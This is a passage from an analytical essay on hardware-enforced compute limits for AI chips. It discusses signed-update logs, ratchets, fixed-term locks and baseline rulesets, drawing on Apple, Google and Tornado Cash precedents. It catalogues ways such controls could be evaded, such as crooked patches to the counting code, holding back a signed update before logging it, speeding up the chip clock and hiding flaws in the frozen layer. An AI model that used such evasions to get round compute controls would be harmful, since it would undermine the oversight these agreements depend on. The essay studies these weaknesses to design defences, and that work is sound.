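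A 2025 case shows both the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company learned of them through its channel for reporting security flaws and a mailing list about certificate logs, and found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

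So outsiders do read the logs, and they caught a mistake that the owner of the address had missed. But they caught it about a year and a half after the first certificate was issued, which in A's case would be six months after the promise to B had ended. Cloudflare missed it even though it runs certificate logs and sells a monitoring service. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes Cloudflare's admission that "We failed three times." Cloudflare's system did not raise alerts for certificates of this type, and its filtering could not have handled the volume of alerts if it had.

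Public logs generally produce too many entries to monitor easily. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* says more than 650,000 customer domains have monitoring switched on, but routine certificate renewals had been filling the alerts with noise. B's task would be much easier, because a log for A's chips might contain a dozen entries a year and B would have a strong motive to read each one on the day it appeared. B would have more difficulty understanding a long change to the counting code, which takes skilled people and time.

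Apple offers between $50,000 and $1 million for serious flaws found in Private Cloud Compute, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*, and provides tools for examining every logged release. It also commissioned Ernst & Young to examine how it sets up the servers, and published the resulting report, which covers the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026). These are good incentives for scrutiny, but they don't show how many releases outsiders have examined. An auditor that A chose and paid would reassure B less than one that B had chosen.

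It is easier to arrange outside checks of a log's structure than of its contents. Cloudflare, for example, audits WhatsApp's log of its users' encryption keys (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi). It confirms that each version of the log follows correctly from the one before, without seeing names, phone numbers or keys. A similar auditor could assure B that nobody had rewritten the log for A's chips, but B would still need somebody to read the updates.

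### Proving that nobody signed an update

B might want proof that the holder has signed nothing at all. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a signature exists is trivial, since anyone with the signed file can show it. They think proving that none exists would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the signing key.

Such a device could keep a count of the signatures it has made and attest to the total. If the count was seven in both January and July, B would know that this device had signed nothing in between. But the proof fails if the holder copied the key before sealing it into the device. It also fails if the holder has another device that B doesn't know about, as a dishonest holder would.

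B's task is easier if the chips refuse unlogged updates, because a secretly signed update then has no effect until somebody logs it. B only has to read the log and confirm that it contains no update that loosens the limit.

B has to read the whole log, however. The operator of an ordinary log can prove that an entry is present, but not that a search has returned every matching entry. If B asked for all updates to A's chips, the operator could leave one out. Transparency.dev therefore advises anyone checking a log to download every entry at least once, which takes seconds for a log with a few dozen entries.

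The holder of a signed update can keep it in reserve without logging it. The keyholders could secretly sign a limit of 10^27 in March, and A could log it in month seven, when its new design is ready. B would see a clean log for six months, even though the keyholders had already approved a change against B's interests.

A waiting period limits the damage if it starts when the update enters the log. The chip can take the date from the witnesses' signatures instead of from the file if each witness includes the time it signed. An update signed in March and logged in July would then take effect 90 days after the July logging date, and B would have the full 90 days even if it could not query any of A's chips.

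## Whether hardware can limit what an update may change

Even with extra signatures, waiting periods and public logs, an update can still loosen the limit. Some designers would instead keep the update channel but make certain changes impossible for anyone. A's engineers could then still repair the code, and B would not have to guess how long the holder will resist pressure to loosen the limit.

In the talk in which he proposed ten-minute updates, Dalrymple also asked that an update be able to restrict all future policies irreversibly, so that authorities can make credible commitments. He had in mind commitments that protect chip owners, in which an authority promises never to restrict certain kinds of computing. B needs a promise that nobody will ever permit a run above 10^26. In principle, the same mechanism could support either promise, depending on which updates it rules out.

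### Updates that can only go one way

One way to build this is to have each chip store a set of permitted rules. An update can select any rule in the set or shrink the set, but it can never add a rule back. Suppose an update removes every limit above 10^26. Later updates can cut A's limit to 10^25 and restore it to 10^26, but they can't bring back 10^27, even if every keyholder approves.

The power to shrink the set of rules is dangerous. A holder who sided with A could delete every rule except "no limit", and no later holder could restrict those chips again. A deletion made by mistake would be just as permanent. It would be safer to require more signatures for shrinking the set than for choosing a rule from it, or to make each deletion temporary.

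A ratchet is a simpler device that lets the rules become stricter or looser, but not both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a ratchet that only allows loosening as more feasible than most limits on future rules. Voluntary updates have much the same effect, because they protect A from stricter rules but still allow loosening, which is the one change B fears.

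The proposal suggests that a loosening ratchet might make sense after a serious AI accident. New chips could start by blocking all large workloads, then allow particular types as people learned they were safe. But better algorithms might make even small workloads dangerous, and the ratchet could not lower the original threshold. Chips with newer rules could refuse to share advanced models with chips without those rules. This would put pressure on owners who depend on other people's models, but not on A, which trains its own.

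A ratchet that only tightens, by contrast, protects B completely against a higher limit, but it lets the holder reduce A's limit to almost nothing. Combining a ceiling with a floor protects both sides, as the table shows for a limit of 10^26 in month seven.

| Restriction on updates | Can the holder raise the limit to 10^27? | Can the holder cut it to 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Ratchet that only loosens | Yes | No |
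| Ratchet that only tightens | No | Yes |
| Ceiling of 10^26 and floor of 10^25 | No | No |
| Fixed-term lock at 10^26 | Not before it expires | Not before it expires |

### A minimum of computing that nobody can revoke

A more general kind of floor is a baseline ruleset, an irrevocable minimum that a chip falls back on when its licence or rules expire. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. They suggest it could always permit any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous and with little bandwidth to the outside world. It could also permit particular workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a known model with its safeguards in place. If authorities signed most popular models, a company that only ran models for customers might never need a licence.

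The baseline protects A, but whether B can accept it depends on how large a cluster it allows. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, while 8,000 chips would need about one. For a twelve-month promise, B could accept a baseline that allowed the smaller cluster, as long as A could not secretly combine several such clusters.

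Petrie and Aarne warn that the baseline is hard to set, because a generous one weakens every later rule and a minimal one is worth little to the owner. Permanently approving a model is also risky, because people may not discover what it can do until long after its release.

A baseline could make voting on updates more acceptable, since a state that lost a vote could fall back on it instead of accepting the new rule. But *International Security Applications* predicts that major states would still refuse any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

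### Why the designers have doubts

Petrie, Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons why early chips probably can't restrict future rules. To reject a forbidden update, a chip needs a formal language for writing rules and an exact definition in that language of what to reject. Their examples of terms that would need defining are "backdoor", "kill switch" and "phoning home". The language would also have to be general enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what it allows.

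For example, a rule might stop a chip whenever a signed message fails to arrive. This could be a sensible emergency brake or a kill switch, depending on who sends the message and why. Political terms are even harder to check. A rule that slows down one type of chip may look neutral even if only one country uses that type.

B's main demand is much easier to define. A chip can enforce a ceiling of 10^26 by comparing two numbers. The difficulty, as before, is that someone could patch the code that counts operations so that it miscounts. Rice's theorem, a general result in computer science, implies that no program can tell for every possible patch whether it counts correctly. The chip could instead require the holder to supply a mathematical proof with each patch, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one. But the designers would still have to decide in advance exactly what the proof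 must show.

Updates must not be able to change the layer that checks them. As with any frozen code, nobody could reliably repair a flaw in that layer, so its developers have to get it right the first time. Dalrymple is more optimistic than the joint report that this can be done. He argues that a project by DARPA, the American military research agency, showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, and he expects AI to make the necessary proofs much cheaper. He is less sure that anyone can secure the hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

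These difficulties favour freezing as little as possible. In the earlier example, where the holder had a 3 percent chance of giving way each month, A's limit had a 66 percent chance of lasting the year on a fully updatable chip and a 78 percent chance on a frozen one. If A freezes only the ceiling, and only a third of the holder's lapses could take the form of a crooked patch, the monthly risk falls to 1 percent. Engineers can still fix bugs, and the limit has about an 84 percent chance of lasting the year.

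Petrie and colleagues also doubt that people with the power to set rules would choose to limit that power. This is a serious problem for a group of states that governs everybody's chips, because each state may want to stay free to change the rules. It is less serious for A, because B will not slow down until it believes in the limit. In January, A has as much reason as B to want a limit that nobody can raise.

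### Locks that expire

Despite these doubts, Petrie and colleagues keep one kind of irrevocable rule. Owners can lock their own chips for a fixed term, and the chips can attest to the lock. They conclude that early flexHEG chips should probably offer only verification, perhaps with such locks.

A fixed-term lock avoids many of the problems with permanent limits. Nobody has to define which future rules are unacceptable, because the present rule stays in force. A mistake lasts only until the lock expires. The lock protects B for the whole term, and it also protects A if it blocks stricter rules as well as looser ones. If A renews a twelve-month lock every nine months, as in the earlier example, B can always count on at least three more months.

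The lock depends on the firmware beneath it. If A can install new firmware in month seven, that firmware may not enforce the lock. The chips could reject all new firmware until the term ends, but then a flaw that A found in month two would go unpatched for ten months. They could also accept a patch during the term only if B had signed it, which would make B a keyholder for those twelve months.

A would benefit from making the chip's clock run fast, because the lock would then expire early. Counting processor cycles instead of calendar time is a weakness for licences, but it is safe for locks in this respect, because leaving the chip idle would only keep it locked for longer.

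When both sides want to lock their chips, one has to go first, and a chip cannot easily make its lock conditional on another chip's. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the sides take turns locking part of their stock. If A and B each had 100,000 chips and locked 10,000 at a time, and one side quit partway, the other would have at most 10,000 more chips locked than the side that quit.

### Phones that refuse their maker's updates

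Phone makers have already faced the danger that a government will order the holder of a signing key to sign a bad update. In February 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the iPhone's operating system without some of its security features and install it on a phone recovered in the San Bernardino terrorist attack investigation. Investigators could then have tried thousands or millions of passcodes electronically. Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) called this a backdoor and argued that the same technique would work on any number of other phones. Apple refused, and the FBI eventually got into the phone without its help.

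Apple's users had been relying on the company's willingness to resist, and Google tried to remove that dependence from its own phones. *Insider Attack Resistance* (Willden, 2018) points out that signing keys must exist somewhere, and that the people with access to them can be coerced or tricked. The security chip in Google's Pixel 2 therefore requires the user's password before it accepts new firmware for checking passwords. Someone can force an update without the password, for instance to refurbish a returned phone, but this erases the secrets that decrypt the user's data.

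This arrangement still allows repairs. According to *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem*, a set of slides from the 2019 Enigma conference, Google can install a new version of the Pixel 2's password-checking program beside the old one. Each secret moves to the new version when the user next needs it.

Apple uses a different method, described in *Sealed Key Protection (SKP)*, in which a device derives one of its keys partly from measurements of its own software. If an attacker changes the software, the device derives a different key and can't decrypt the data. Before a legitimate update, the hardware re-encrypts the necessary key using the measurements expected from the new software. According to Apple's *Protecting user data in the face of attack*, the protection covers iPhone chips from the A11 onwards and guards against changes to the system version or security settings that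 the user hasn't authorized.

With the A12 chip, Apple added a restriction in the Boot ROM, the built-in code that runs first when a chip starts. Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes* says this code blocks access to passcode-protected data when a phone enters recovery or firmware-update mode. This is close to the fixed bottom layer that Petrie and colleagues describe, but it is much narrower because it blocks access in two well-defined modes and doesn't have to determine whether new software is acceptable.

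These phones show that ordinary commercial hardware can limit what a validly signed update achieves. But on a Pixel 2, the person at risk knows the password, so both Google and the user must consent to an update. The equivalent for A's chips is a rule requiring B's signature as well as the holder's for any looser limit. B could then veto an increase or agree to one.

Erasing secrets also deters forced updates better on a phone than on an AI chip, because the phone's attacker wants the data that would be erased, whereas A wants computing power. If a forced update erased only a chip's attestation key, B would learn that something was wrong, but A could keep training. To deter A, a forced update would have to disable the chip, as opening a flexHEG enclosure does.

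### Throwing away the key

Apple gave up its ability to update the hardware security modules that protect backups of users' passwords. These modules are tamper-resistant computers that store keys. Cryptography Engineering (2016) explains that Apple could originally have reprogrammed them to reveal the stored secrets or allow unlimited guesses at a passcode. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* says that the cards needed to change the firmware "have been destroyed". The modules allow ten attempts to recover a backup, and they delete their private key if anyone tries to alter their firmware.

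Outsiders cannot fully confirm that such a channel is closed. Cryptography Engineering notes that Apple's procedure relies partly on people stating that they made no copies of the signing keys. B would face the same doubt if A's holder announced that it had destroyed its key. A chip with no code for accepting updates would be easier to trust, because an expert could take apart and inspect a sample.

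The drawback is that Apple can't fix a bug without wiping the modules and starting again. It can accept this risk because users who lose a backup get a message and can enrol again. If someone found a flaw in the frozen layer of A's chips, A and B might have to choose between replacing the chips and ending the agreement.

Google protects Android backups in a similar way. Kensinger (2018), in *Google and Android have your back by protecting your backups*, says that the chip's firmware limits wrong guesses and that nobody can update the firmware without erasing the chip's contents. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to audit the system. SecurityWeek reported that the auditors found two critical flaws in the firmware, which Google fixed immediately. Finding critical flaws in firmware with such a narrow purpose supports the worry about getting a frozen layer right the first time. It also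 suggests that outsiders should examine the frozen layer before B relies on it.

### Contracts that nobody controls

Some Ethereum developers have permanently given up control of their smart contracts. Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency comes from by pooling many users' deposits, so that observers can't easily match them with later withdrawals. Its developers could at first change the pool contracts, but in 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that made at least twenty contracts unchangeable, including the pools. Owners of the project's token can still vote on new projects and optional features, but not on the pools.

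In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued. In *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled that the unchangeable contracts were not the "property" of a foreign national or entity, so the law the Treasury had relied on did not allow it to block them. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that nobody could control these contracts or stop others from using them. It adds that the ruling may have limited reach, because many similar projects keep some control over their services.

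The court was interpreting a sanctions law, not judging whether a promise was credible, but it did distinguish a rule that its authors can still change from one they can't. Hobbes's sovereign is free of the law because he can repeal it whenever he likes, a power Tornado Cash's developers no longer had after the ceremony.

The case also shows a drawback of a rule without an escape clause. When criminals began using the pools, the developers could not exclude them, yet Dutch authorities arrested one developer and American prosecutors charged two others with money laundering. A chip maker that had given up its power to change a ceiling might likewise be punished for what customers did under it, which could discourage other manufacturers from making the same promise.

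### The next chip

McCallum's relocation argument depends on there being no absolute means of commitment, and an unchangeable ceiling comes close to one for the chips already in A's data centres. No keyholder can raise the ceiling, so A gains nothing by bribing one, and A's government gains nothing by appointing a more cooperative one. Unless the hardware has a flaw, the relocation argument therefore doesn't apply to those chips.

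But people can sometimes get around a fixed rule by changing something around it. A reader of the Cryptography Engineering post pointed out that Apple could update its phones to send passcodes to another system. The security modules would still enforce their limit of ten guesses, but the limit would no longer protect anyone. A fixed rule can also depend on something beneath it that can be changed, as when Arbitrum's Security Council moved funds without having the key. B should therefore ask what else the ceiling relies on, including the counting code and the chip's clock.

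The manufacturer could also build a hidden flaw into the frozen layer before selling the chip, and that flaw would be as permanent as the ceiling. *International Security Applications* suggests that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs differed. Each bloc could also build the secure enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make them strong. In the proposal's example, duplication might raise overhead from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. Petrie and colleagues also propose that experts take sample chips apart and compare them with the published design.

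Even then, a manufacturer could produce the same accelerator without a ceiling, and leaving out a restriction should take much less time than designing one. A state that makes its own chips could leave an agreement this way, though only gradually. *International Security Applications* notes that no single state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips, and suggests that governments could deliberately keep it that way. Several countries would then have to cooperate to make a chip with looser limits, much as an update that loosens the rules needs several signatures.

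For a twelve-month promise, the next generation of chips matters only if A can get enough of them within the year. It matters more than the ceiling on today's chips if the promise lasts ten years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Once today's chips reached that point, B would be relying on what manufacturers and governments had decided to build into the newer ones.
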